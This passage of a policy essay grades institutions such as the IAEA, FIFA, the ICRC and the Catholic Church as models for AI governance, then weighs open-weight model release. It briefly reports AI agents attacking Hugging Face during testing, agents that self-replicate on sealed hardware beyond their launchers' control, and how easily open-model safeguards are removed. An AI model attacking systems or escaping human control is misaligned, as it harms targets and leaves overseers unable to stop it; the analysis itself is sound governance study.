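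Getting countries to adopt that revision tested the committee's authority. In July 2023 American regulators proposed rules that would have required the largest banks to hold about 19% more capital. Banks campaigned hard against them, and in September 2024 a senior Federal Reserve official outlined a version that would require about 9% more. The United States had adopted neither by the end of 2025. Britain and the European Union postponed parts of their own rules, partly to avoid putting their banks at a disadvantage.

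The committee is only partly decentralised because it decides by consensus, which lets a major member hold up a standard. It is partly accountable, since outsiders can comment on drafts and read the final standards but cannot penalise the committee. It meets the durability requirement, having revised its main standards several times in 52 years. Its reach is partial because, although the United States and China are both members, either can weaken a standard at home.

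### The Red Cross

The ICRC visits prisoners of war, traces missing people and promotes the laws of war. Its members are all Swiss and choose their own successors. The idea was that citizens of a neutral country could talk to both sides in any war.

That neutrality did not make them independent of Switzerland's government. In October 1942 the committee, which knew that Germany was deporting Jews, met to discuss a public appeal about the treatment of civilians in the war. Many members supported an appeal, but Philipp Etter, a committee member who was also president of Switzerland, argued against it, and the committee decided not to issue one. The ICRC has since acknowledged that it failed the victims of the Holocaust.

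No outsider could have overruled the committee in 1942, and none can today. The ICRC publishes audited accounts, and the governments that fund it can question it or reduce their funding. But its reports on prison visits are confidential, because governments might otherwise refuse to let its staff in. Donors therefore cannot judge much of its most important work, and prisoners have no forum where they can complain about that work. The ICRC gets a partial rating for accountability.

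The International Committee of the Red Cross is only partly decentralised, because its members all come from one country and its income depends on voluntary gifts from a few governments. In late 2025 it announced it would cut its 2026 budget by 17% and eliminate about 2,900 jobs. Unlike the IAEA, it has no legal claim to money that governments choose not to give.

The ICRC is the oldest of the six and easily meets the durability requirement. It has kept its purpose for 163 years while helping governments to extend the laws of war. Its reach is partial because it needs permission to enter a prison. The United States admitted it to Guantánamo Bay in 2002 but for years hid other detainees from it in secret CIA prisons.

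### FIFA

FIFA's decisions take effect almost everywhere. In August 2022, FIFA suspended India's football association because administrators appointed by the country's Supreme Court were running it. The court ended their mandate within a week, and FIFA lifted the suspension. FIFA had no legal power over the court, but India wanted to stay in international football and was about to host a youth World Cup.

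Outsiders have had much less power over FIFA. On 27 May 2015 Swiss police arrested seven football officials at a Zurich hotel at the request of American prosecutors, who accused officials and marketing executives of arranging more than $150 million in bribes over 24 years. Two days later FIFA's members re-elected their president, Sepp Blatter, who was not among those charged. He announced his resignation within a week.

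The prosecutors could act because some of the alleged payments had passed through American banks. They were enforcing criminal law, so they could not have investigated a bad decision that involved no crime. They treated FIFA itself as a victim and later awarded it and other football bodies a share of the money recovered. European courts can strike down FIFA rules that break competition law, but nobody outside FIFA can make it explain why it chose one World Cup host over another, so it only barely qualifies as partially accountable.

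FIFA is only partly decentralised. Each of its 211 associations has one vote, but many small ones depend on FIFA grants, so a president who controls the grants has an advantage with the people who are supposed to check the president's power. After the 2015 corruption scandal, FIFA limited its presidents to three terms. In 2022 its council decided that Gianni Infantino's first three years did not count towards the limit, which could let him stay until 2031.

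FIFA passes on both durability and reach, which made its faults harder to escape.

### The marks

| Institution | Decentralisation | External accountability | Durability | Global reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Pass: majority votes, no veto | Partial: UN debates its work but cannot penalise it | Pass: 69 years, stronger inspections since the 1990s | Partial: nuclear powers choose which sites to open |
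| UN panel on AI | Partial: one list of candidates, donors' shares unknown | Partial: Assembly can question or end it, but key facts are missing | Partial: one year old | Fail: gives advice only |
| ICANN and IETF | Pass: no government or payer in control | Pass: outside officials and reviewers can intervene | Partial: 28 and 40 years old | Pass: networks everywhere need common addresses |
| Basel Committee | Partial: a major member can block consensus | Partial: consults outsiders, faces no penalty | Pass: 52 years, several revisions | Partial: depends on national adoption |
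| ICRC | Partial: all-Swiss membership, voluntary funding | Partial: donors can cut funds but not see visit reports | Pass: 163 years | Partial: needs permission to enter |
| FIFA | Partial: grants tie voters to leaders | Partial: courts can act, but only on breaches of law | Pass: 122 years | Pass: suspension works almost everywhere |

Several of these marks are contestable. The IAEA would pass the accountability test if its member governments counted as outsiders, as Grant and Keohane treat them. A stricter judge could fail the Basel Committee on reach, because its standards bind nobody until a government acts, and might also fail FIFA on accountability. A literal reading of the decentralisation test would give FIFA a pass, since no single government, company or outside funder controls it. The UN panel's partial mark for decentralisation could become a pass once it publishes what each donor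 gives. The durability marks are the least contestable, because they depend mostly on dates.

The six institutions most often miss external accountability, although the only outright fail is for reach. Only ICANN and the IETF pass on accountability, compared with four passes for durability and two for each of the other requirements. One likely reason is that founders need governments, donors or members to join, and none of them gains much by letting outsiders punish the new body. A designer should therefore settle accountability before the founding members have interests to protect.

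### Whether several bodies could cover for one another

No institution in the table passes all four tests. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which examines several of the same bodies, argues that AI needs a set of functions more than a copy of any one institution. It expects a network of institutions to share four functions: managing serious risks, setting common standards, building scientific agreement and widening access. Microsoft would be among the companies these institutions govern, and a loose network might suit it better than a single strong regulator, but the idea should still be judged on its merits.

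Institutions can borrow some strengths from one another. An inspectorate like the IAEA would be more accountable if an independent review panel like ICANN's could hear complaints against it. Finlay suggests linking the UN panel with the international network of government AI testing institutes, so that the panel gets better measurements and the institutes hear from more countries.

Reach is harder to borrow, because governing a dangerous model takes several steps and each one has to work. Suppose that a scientific panel recognises a danger 90% of the time, a standards committee then writes an adequate rule 80% of the time, inspectors get into the data centre 70% of the time, and a government acts on what they find 60% of the time. The chance that the whole chain works is

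0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 30%

A second, fully independent inspectorate with the same 70% chance of getting in would raise the chance of success at that step to 91%, but would raise the chance that the whole chain succeeds only to about 39%, because adding bodies at one step does not make up for a government that refuses to act at the next.

The combination would therefore need rules for passing a case from one body to the next. If the panel identified a serious danger, the standards committee would have to respond within 60 days. If a country turned inspectors away, restrictions on its chip imports would begin automatically unless a majority of members voted to stop them.

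The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a rule of this kind. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the next month. Russia and China refused to recognise them, and more than a year later inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites.

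## Churches and the commons as candidates

Most of the institutions graded so far depend on governments for authority or on companies for some of their money. Jordan Hall, an entrepreneur and essayist, argues that people who see only a choice between state and market have overlooked a third option. He made the case in February 2025 in *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, an episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. Rutt is an old friend who shares many of Hall's worries about AI but not his religion.

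### Hall's argument

Hall's third option is the commons, which usually means something that people share and manage together, such as a medieval village's farmland. Hall thinks those fields were the remains of an older way of life in which custom and worship held people together, so he also calls this third domain the church. He means any group whose shared practices and highest values make it more than a collection of individuals, such as a Christian congregation or ancient Athens under the goddess Athena.

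Hall begins with incentives. Companies pursue profit and states pursue advantage over their rivals, and neither can easily stop while the others continue. His example is the argument that the United States must invest $500 billion in AI or China will win. Better AI also speeds up AI development, so Hall expects power to concentrate among the few people closest to that process, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, while everyone else would matter only as long as they were useful.

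Hall argues that to resist these incentives, people need values they rank above money and power, and companions who will hold them to those values. After he and his partner were baptised, a friend told them they were living in sin because they had not properly married. He accepted the rebuke because he trusted that she shared his values and was not trying to manipulate him.

Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values that people intend it to have. Hall says an AI can be aligned only with something that has a soul, which a person has and a close community can have, but humanity as a whole does not. The point also holds without the idea of a soul, because eight billion people disagree about what matters, and anyone who claims to align a model with "humanity" has to decide whose values count.

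Hall concludes that each person should have their own AI. It would run on hardware in the owner's home, learn from the owner's private life, screen calls and messages, and coach the owner to live by the values they profess. He thinks this is affordable because others can reproduce an expensive AI discovery for a thousandth of the original cost or less. He also expects people to prefer such an assistant to a company's model, since no company could match its knowledge of its owner.

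The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only a community of shared values can restrain states and markets. California's attorney general helped stop the sale of the .org registry using ordinary legal powers, which didn't require anyone involved to share a faith. A close group can also enforce bad values, as the administrators of Croatian Wikipedia did. Personal alignment has a similar problem, because an AI loyal to its owner would also help an owner who wanted to poison a city. Hall's remedy is the coaching, but an owner who controls the hardware could presumably switch it off.

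### Rutt's secular version

Rutt doubts that a community needs a god. He proposes that members adopt by consensus a short list of "accords", for example to increase human well-being while taking no more from nature than it can bear. Members would change or abandon any that worked badly. Different communities could try different accords within a few common principles and share what they learned.

Hall replies that this is already a religion, since the members would organise their lives around something they treat as highest. The disagreement is partly about the word "religion", but Rutt's version has a practical advantage. An institution can correct its rules more easily if it calls them provisional rather than sacred, and the durability test requires the power to correct. People of different faiths could also sign the same accords for different reasons.

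Rutt and Hall also disagree a little about the technology. Rutt would link each person's AI to those of people they trust, so that the network could filter out bad information. Hall says the AIs' owners must sort out their own values first, and that ethical people will then connect with one another anyway.

Neither of them describes the monitors, penalties and courts that Elinor Ostrom found in commons that lasted. Their community relies mainly on members knowing and trusting one another, which limits its size. Rutt keeps his examples to about 150 people, roughly the number of relationships one person can maintain, and admits that going beyond that is much harder. If groups of 150 each sent one delegate to a higher group of 150, and so on, the world's population would need five levels. Most people would never have met anyone above the second level, so the trust that makes the small group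 work would not extend to the people at the top.

### Restraining a large laboratory

Because a congregation cannot inspect a data centre, Hall and Rutt rely on the people who work in one. Rutt imagines the most talented AI researchers deciding that Hall is right, leaving their employers and forming ethical communities to develop AI themselves. Hall thinks this could happen quickly, because a laboratory's power lies more in its staff than in its capital. He believes many of OpenAI's early employees joined to build something good and have been betrayed.

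The threat to resign has some force, since a laboratory needs scarce experts. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, staff with valuable shares helped to bring him back. Hall's own account of AI also weakens the threat, since he supposes that AI tools might triple a software developer's output. If 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 developers resigned and the tools tripled the output of the other 700, the laboratory would produce 2.1 times as much as before. It would also keep its chips and trained models. The people most likely to resign are also the most scrupulous, so the remaining staff might be less willing to object to a dangerous project.

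These communities would fail the test of global reach as governing bodies, because their decisions would bind a developer only if its staff chose to follow them. They would also fail the test of accountability, because members answer to one another and outsiders have no right to demand anything. They could still play a smaller role by giving money, legal advice and moral support to engineers who risk their careers by refusing an order or reporting a hidden incident.

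### What the pope asks for and what he leaves to others

The Catholic Church has the scale that Hall's communities lack, with about 1.4 billion members, and it has lasted nearly 2,000 years. *Catholicism's global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (Religion Watch, 2026) quotes the theologian James Keating as saying that no other global body is in a position to bring morality and human dignity into the discussion of AI.

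In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to AI. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), he calls for clear responsibility at every stage, from the people who design an AI system to those who rely on it for a decision. He says it must be possible to identify someone who can justify the decision, answer a challenge to it and repair any harm. This is close to the accountability test, but Leo applies it mainly to the makers and users of AI and says less about their regulators. He also rules out leaving lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to machines.

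Leo's most original argument concerns subsidiarity, the preference for deciding at the lowest capable level, which Catholics have often used to defend families and local associations against the state. He argues that the large technology companies, which control the data, the expertise and the terms of access, have replaced the state as the highest level in digital life. The principle therefore limits them. He asks for independent checks, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and ways to appeal. He adds that communities should help set the standards, not merely supervise how standards written by others are applied.

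Leo shares Hall's doubts about alignment, writing that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few." Hall would give each person a separate AI, whereas Leo wants public debate about the values in these systems, together with strong laws, independent oversight and politicians willing to slow development down. He also suggests managing data as a shared good, in a form of commons where the state still writes and enforces the rules.

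The encyclical contains no design for a regulator, such as a threshold for dangerous models, an inspection procedure or a scale of penalties. Leo explains that the Church does not claim the functions of the state and that its social teaching is not a set of technical solutions. On behalf of the world's largest church, he declines the role that Hall would give to churches. He leaves regulation to governments and calls for more effective international institutions, including a reformed United Nations.

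On 30 October Leo went further, telling AI researchers at the Vatican that the principles are already known but that institutions able to protect the common good are missing, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight, and ways to challenge decisions and remedy harm. The Vatican has an AI commission, which first met on 17 June according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission holds 1st meeting*, but it brings together the Vatican's own departments and does not regulate anyone.

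### The Church against the four tests

Leo's modesty does not settle whether the Church could do the job, and its record is useful to anyone designing another long-lived institution.

The Catholic Church fails on decentralisation. Canon law gives the pope full authority over the whole Church, with no appeal against his decisions, and popes appoint the cardinals who elect their successors. This protects the Church from outside control, because no company or government can outvote the pope, but it still lets one person dictate. Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026) criticises Leo for preparing the encyclical without continuing the broad consultation begun under Pope Francis. Leo says that subsidiarity should guide the Church's own government, and he wants lay members to take part through bodies that are more than nominal. Carrying this out would be a real change, though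 a later pope could reverse it.

The Church's contacts with the AI industry need watching too. Since 2016 technologists have met Church officials at the Minerva Dialogues, annual conferences in Rome that are closed to the public. Religion Watch relays an argument from The Atlantic that these meetings make the executives look more ethical and help the Church recover some influence. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke when Leo presented the encyclical. In the *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the pope thanked Olah and accepted an invitation to "walk together". None of this is evidence of capture, and Olah admitted at the event that every leading laboratory has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. But a moral adviser should publish who attends such meetings and what they discuss, for the same reasons a regulator should.

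The Catholic Church barely earns a partial grade on accountability, as the sexual abuse crisis shows. Hurley (2026), a professor of management at Fordham University, argues in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures* that the Church failed to protect children for decades because it could not learn. Hurley blames secrecy, obedience and deference to clergy, all reinforced by canon law and Church culture. A steep hierarchy made honest self-examination almost impossible.

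The dates support him. A report identified abuse as a widespread problem in 1985. Pope John Paul II issued his first formal communication on the crisis eight years later. It treated abuse mainly as a sin and included a paragraph condemning sensationalism in the media. In 2002, seventeen years after the report, a Boston Globe investigation forced the Church to confront the problem, and the American bishops then adopted new rules to protect children. Many people in the Church had known that priests were abusing children, but according to a study that the bishops commissioned, nobody had grasped the scale.

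This is also the best evidence against Hall's idea that members of a community with shared values will correct one another. These people shared a faith, a moral code and a practice of confessing their faults, but they lacked an outsider who had access to the facts and no duty to obey. Leo seems to accept this. He thanks journalists for exposing abuse and writes that the Church must not wait for others to force it to face the truth. He also recommends regular assessments of how ministers use their authority, but if the Church does these itself, they will have the same weakness as a laboratory's internal audit.

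Outsiders have some power over the Church, since courts can imprison priests and make dioceses pay victims. But no outside body can remove a bishop who has broken no law or require the pope to explain a decision. A similar limit kept FIFA at the bottom of the partial grade.

The Church passes the durability test more easily than any body in the previous comparison, but it has sometimes corrected itself very slowly. Leo admits that popes once helped to legitimise the enslavement of "infidels" and that the Church took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery is incompatible with human dignity, and he asks for pardon. An AI regulator that slow could truthfully claim that it had kept its purpose and could still amend its rules, but it would be useless. The durability test should therefore be paired with a limit on how long the body may take to answer a serious complaint.

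Hurley also thinks it is difficult for an institution built on tradition to change without losing its identity. He suggests developing the theologian Yves Congar's approach, in which reformers reinterpret a tradition instead of abandoning it. A governing body's charter could help by stating each rule's purpose, so that later directors can tell when the rule no longer serves that purpose.

The Church does not meet the requirement of global reach. It has members in almost every country, but no developer has to obey it, and the Chinese government restricts the Church's own activities.

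### Influence without the power to stop anyone

The Church fails two of the requirements outright, so it should not be the governing body. It might still help create one, if its moral influence can sway the people who hold power.

Benjamin Jensen, in CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, credits the Church with tying the national debate on AI to the question of what it means to be human, which American politicians had not done. Tech Policy Press' *Can the Pope's Magnifica Humanitas Rally Support for Technology Governance* calls the encyclical a ringing endorsement of technology governance at a time when even the European Union seemed to be retreating from it. The Church can also reach parliaments through Catholic legislators. Pope Leo spoke about AI to a network of them in August (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026).

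This shows that people are listening, but not that any developer has delayed a model. Four months after the encyclical, six American companies signed the White House accord, which has no penalties. The theologian Raúl Zegarra (2026) leaves open whether the powerful will heed the pope or other people will have to build power of their own. Jacobin objects that the encyclical identifies injustices clearly but says little about which organised groups could confront the people responsible.

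In the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, Alex Friedman doubts that the Church will set the agenda on technology. He instead proposes an agreement among sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and large endowments, which together manage more than $75 trillion. These investors would invest only in companies that met agreed standards of AI oversight, with independent safety audits for the riskiest. He argues that they have good reason to do so because a fund invested across the whole economy loses from a disaster anywhere.

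One of Friedman's precedents combines moral authority with financial pressure. In 1977 the Reverend Leon Sullivan wrote principles on labour and civil rights for American companies in apartheid South Africa, and large investors pressed companies to follow them. Ten years later Sullivan renounced the principles and called for companies to leave the country. He evidently no longer thought the principles were enough, even with investors enforcing them.

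An investors' agreement could start before governments agree on a treaty, but it would give great influence over safety to whoever has the most money. Some of the largest funds belong to Gulf states that are trying to attract AI developers, and a laboratory could turn to investors outside the agreement. The agreement might put extra pressure on companies, but it could not replace inspectors who have a legal right to enter.

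### Speaking for other faiths and for none

About five people in six are not Catholic. Leo addresses everyone of goodwill, says the Church has no monopoly on truth, and wants to work with other religions. But his case for human dignity ultimately rests on the belief that God created people in his image. The encyclical also defines the family as founded on the union of a man and a woman, a definition that many people, including some Catholics, reject.

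Much of Pope Leo's argument about power does not depend on his theology. Mathias Risse of Harvard University starts from accountability and human rights, and concludes that he and the pope have identified the same institutional failure. Someone designing an institution could use Leo's demands for appeals and independent checks without accepting anything he says about God.

People can agree with some of the pope's conclusions without accepting him as their representative. Meghan Sullivan, a Catholic philosopher who has attended the Minerva Dialogues, says that technology leaders treat Catholicism as a stand-in for the concerns of ordinary people. This is convenient for the leaders, but many of those people, including Hindus and atheists, never chose the Church to speak for them.

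Religion Watch also reports on a study by researchers at four religious universities in the United States: Brigham Young (Mormon), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). They found that nearly every AI model they tested was biased in favour of Catholicism and against Jehovah's Witnesses. A Catholic-led regulator would have trouble persuading Jehovah's Witnesses that it would treat that bias as a fault.

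A council of many religions would represent more people, but it would still leave out people with no religion, and its members would disagree about much of what each holds sacred. They could probably agree on a short list of limits, like Rutt's accords, that each could defend for its own reasons. Leo's rule against letting machines make lethal decisions is a good candidate, since a Buddhist, a Muslim and an atheist could all support it.

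The governing body should consult religious and secular associations when it writes such limits and let them bring complaints to its public advocate, but it should not give them votes on releases or stop orders. A bishop or an imam may see a harm that engineers have missed, but checking the model and, if necessary, shutting it down requires technical staff and legal powers.

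## Open release of model weights as a partial answer

Jordan Hall's plan to give each person an AI that runs at home depends on some developer publishing a model's weights. A company that runs a model as an online service can change it or cut off a user at any time, but it can't change a copy that someone has downloaded or stop them from using it. For that reason, some people who distrust both companies and governments see open release as an alternative to a powerful regulator.

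### What a developer gives away

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model privately, study its internal workings, and retrain it for a new task or to remove its safeguards. Developers usually don't release the other materials they used to build the model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that most leading Chinese companies publish their weights but not their training data, the steps they used to prepare it, or their training code. A user can therefore alter the model but can't rebuild it or check what data it was trained on.

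Users also need computers that can run the model. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding it in memory requires 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university could manage that, but few households could. Smaller models improve quickly, however, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, those that fit on a consumer graphics chip were matching the performance of frontier models within a year.

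Training a model takes far more chips than running one. ChinaTalk puts the largest training runs behind released Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. If an H100 performs 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, such a run needs about 5,700 chips for 100 days, more than 300 times as many as it takes to hold Kimi K3. Publishing a model's weights therefore lets others use that model without giving them the means to train the next one.

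### The argument that openness breaks monopoly

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made an early case for open release in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developing frontier models. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, any more than a computer or a pen, and that a regulator who wants a guarantee of safety must therefore keep the public away from the full model and allow only a restricted service.

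Howard thought restricting access to the weights would itself be dangerous. People inside the companies could use the full models to build better ones, which would increase their lead. Anyone who wanted power would try to steal the weights or get a job at one of the companies or agencies that controlled them. A board that licensed developers might become the most powerful group in the world, and an obvious target for capture. Howard preferred to publish powerful models, because he thought most people would use them to create and protect. He wanted to regulate risky uses, such as medicine.

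Howard's warning about unequal access has held up well, since Anthropic now reserves one of its models, Mythos Preview, for selected organisations. Other parts of the essay have not. Howard expected any large company to be able to train its own model for about $100 million, but by 2025 the leading training run cost around $500 million. He also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so a rule that covered only customers' uses would not have applied to them.

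More recent defenders make the political point without claiming that openness is safe. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, argues that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including an AI system itself. It describes the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted to free computing from companies like IBM, and whose movement led to the personal computer. But it concedes that computers became smaller and cheaper, whereas AI systems improve by using ever larger data centres.

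The strongest current evidence for openness is commercial. Customers are harder to exploit when they have a much cheaper alternative. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If open models stay close enough at a fraction of the price, the leading laboratories' profit margins will shrink. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares an open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 on cybersecurity tasks that both always solved. At advertised prices, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 a task and Anthropic's cost $12.50.

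### The argument that power stays with the owners of computers

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made the best-known reply in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accept that openness lets outsiders inspect and reuse a model, but deny that openness alone spreads power. A few large companies still own the data centres and the most valuable data, and control the software most developers build with. These companies can use outsiders' improvements without paying for them, and can cite their openness when they lobby against regulation.

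Events in 2026 support the point about computers. The United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Z.ai gives its weights away, but it still cannot train without hardware that others control. Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. Many customers who choose a rival's open model will still pay Amazon to run it.

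The two arguments are compatible. Open weights weaken a monopoly over the use of existing models, but a few companies still decide what the next models can do and whether to publish them. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, released the latest version of its flagship without weights. People who had built on earlier versions kept their copies but could not make Alibaba publish the new weights.

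### How far open models trail

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

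Other measures give longer lags, especially for cybersecurity.

| What the test measured | Date | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
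| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a cybersecurity gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. It may now be widening. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of the chip restrictions and because American companies have made distillation (training one model on another's answers) harder. All these figures exclude stronger models that laboratories have not released, so the true gap is larger.

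AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But the gap is only a few months, which is short for a hospital that updates its systems once a year.

### Evidence of misuse

Attackers already use open models. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Epoch AI showed that month that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. When AISI tested recent open models, their safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

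Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for help during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

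None of this shows how much harm open release has added. Some of those hackers would have used another tool, and the worst known incident of the year involved a closed developer's agents. But the publisher of an open model can't suspend an account or withdraw the model when it discovers misuse, as a closed developer can.

### China's draft export controls

Because the best open models are Chinese, their supply depends partly on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026, it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's interpretation, a company would need a licence to export the weights of any model that passed one of three thresholds: 10^26 operations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking on measures such as performance or usage. Kimi K3 passes the parameter threshold. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had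 reached the training threshold.

The draft is lenient toward open releases. It would exempt technology that is already public, so nobody would have to withdraw Kimi K3. For new open releases, the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences, which would let a company go ahead once it has registered, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry has also promised easier exports among members of WAICO, the organisation China founded in Shanghai. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to publish their models openly, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

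Some technologies would face an outright ban, including tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. Public comment closed on 15 November, and five days later a summary by the law firm Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), still described the scope as unsettled.

If the draft becomes law, companies would need licences, even if approval were automatic at first. One ministry could then slow or stop the main supply of strong open models by making approval less automatic. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules are final, which leaves less time for safety testing.

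### Open release against the four tests

Open release has no charter or board, but the tests still apply to the decisions that matter, namely who may use a published model and for what.

Open release partly decentralises control over AI. No company or government can dictate how people use copies that have spread across the world. But one developer can decide alone whether to publish the next model, and under the Chinese draft one ministry could block its release.

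Open release fails on external accountability. Outsiders can examine the weights, but they cannot find out what thousands of anonymous users are doing with them, let alone demand reasons for it. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) separates two problems that people often confuse. In an "accountability gap", nobody can find a responsible party. Someone might retrain an open model under a false name and run it on chips rented with cryptocurrency. In an "incapacitation gap", the authorities know who is responsible, but that person cannot change or stop the running system. A developer that regrets publishing its weights is in this position, even if it is willing to help.

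Hu and Rong illustrate the incapacitation gap with Tornado Cash, a blockchain service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the software kept running because nobody could turn it off. A project called Spore.fun is already a small-scale AI equivalent. Its agents run on sealed hardware, hold their own cryptocurrency and have produced five generations of new agents, and the people who launched them cannot inspect or stop them.

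Each gap needs its own remedy. A law could close some accountability gaps by requiring a registered company to answer for each AI agent, but fining that company would not stop an agent it cannot control. Hu and Rong therefore propose building limits into the technical systems that agents run on, much as a road barrier keeps cars apart whether or not drivers obey the law. They recognise that whoever designs these limits holds political power, and want the design to be transparent and open to challenge. However, agents, or the people who launch them, could avoid the limits by moving to a system without them.

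The Tornado Cash case is more encouraging than Hu and Rong conclude. They note that sanctions sharply reduced the service's business because other companies stopped dealing with it, even though the software survived. A governing body could put similar pressure on cloud companies and on websites that host models. This would work best for the largest models, which need a rack of expensive chips, and worst for small ones that run on a home computer.

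Open release gets a partial grade for durability. A copy of the weights can outlast its developer, but the developer cannot correct it, so a flaw found next year will remain in every copy whose owner ignores the fix. A copy also loses its value as a defence against monopoly once newer closed models are far ahead, so the defence lasts only while somebody keeps releasing new weights.

Open release fails the test of global reach. Weights cross borders more easily than any treaty, but the developer's safeguards and licence terms take effect only where users choose to keep them. Because it fails two of the tests, open release cannot replace a governing body, though it can still limit what a monopolist can charge or forbid.

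### Options between open and closed

A developer can stage a release to give defenders time before it publishes the weights. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. Developers currently decide for themselves how long to wait and whom to warn. A long delay by one company achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score, so a developer that held back a model of that level for six months would have protected the public for only about two months. A longer delay would have to bind every developer near the frontier to be useful, and only governments or a governing body could impose that.

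Developers can also publish a weakened model. Tencent and Moonshot both reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release, after the government had signalled its concern. The companies choose what to remove, and outsiders have to trust that they removed enough. AISI warns that users can often undo training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Leaving an ability out is probably harder to reverse, but if someone restores it, the developer can't fix the copies already downloaded.

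Tiered access keeps the weights private and gives some users more access than others. Anthropic, for example, has let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defensive security work and, in collaboration with the US government, has let a select group test the cyber abilities of its most advanced systems. The company can still withdraw the model, but it and one government choose who can use it for defence. A governing body should at least publish the criteria for access and let applicants appeal to its tribunal. Even then, Howard's objection would stand, because the company's own staff would have the fullest access.

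Sharing the weights only with vetted organisations would do more to counter monopoly. The governing body would set standards for security and conduct, and any university, public institute or company that met them could receive the weights and alter the model without the developer's permission. This would also give the body more power and give established companies a reason to press for standards that only they could meet.

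Theft is the other difficulty. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of n organisations loses them is

1 − 0.99^n

which is about 5% for five organisations and 39% for fifty. The body could reduce this risk by keeping the weights in five secure centres and letting fifty vetted teams work there. The teams would have less freedom than with their own copies, however.

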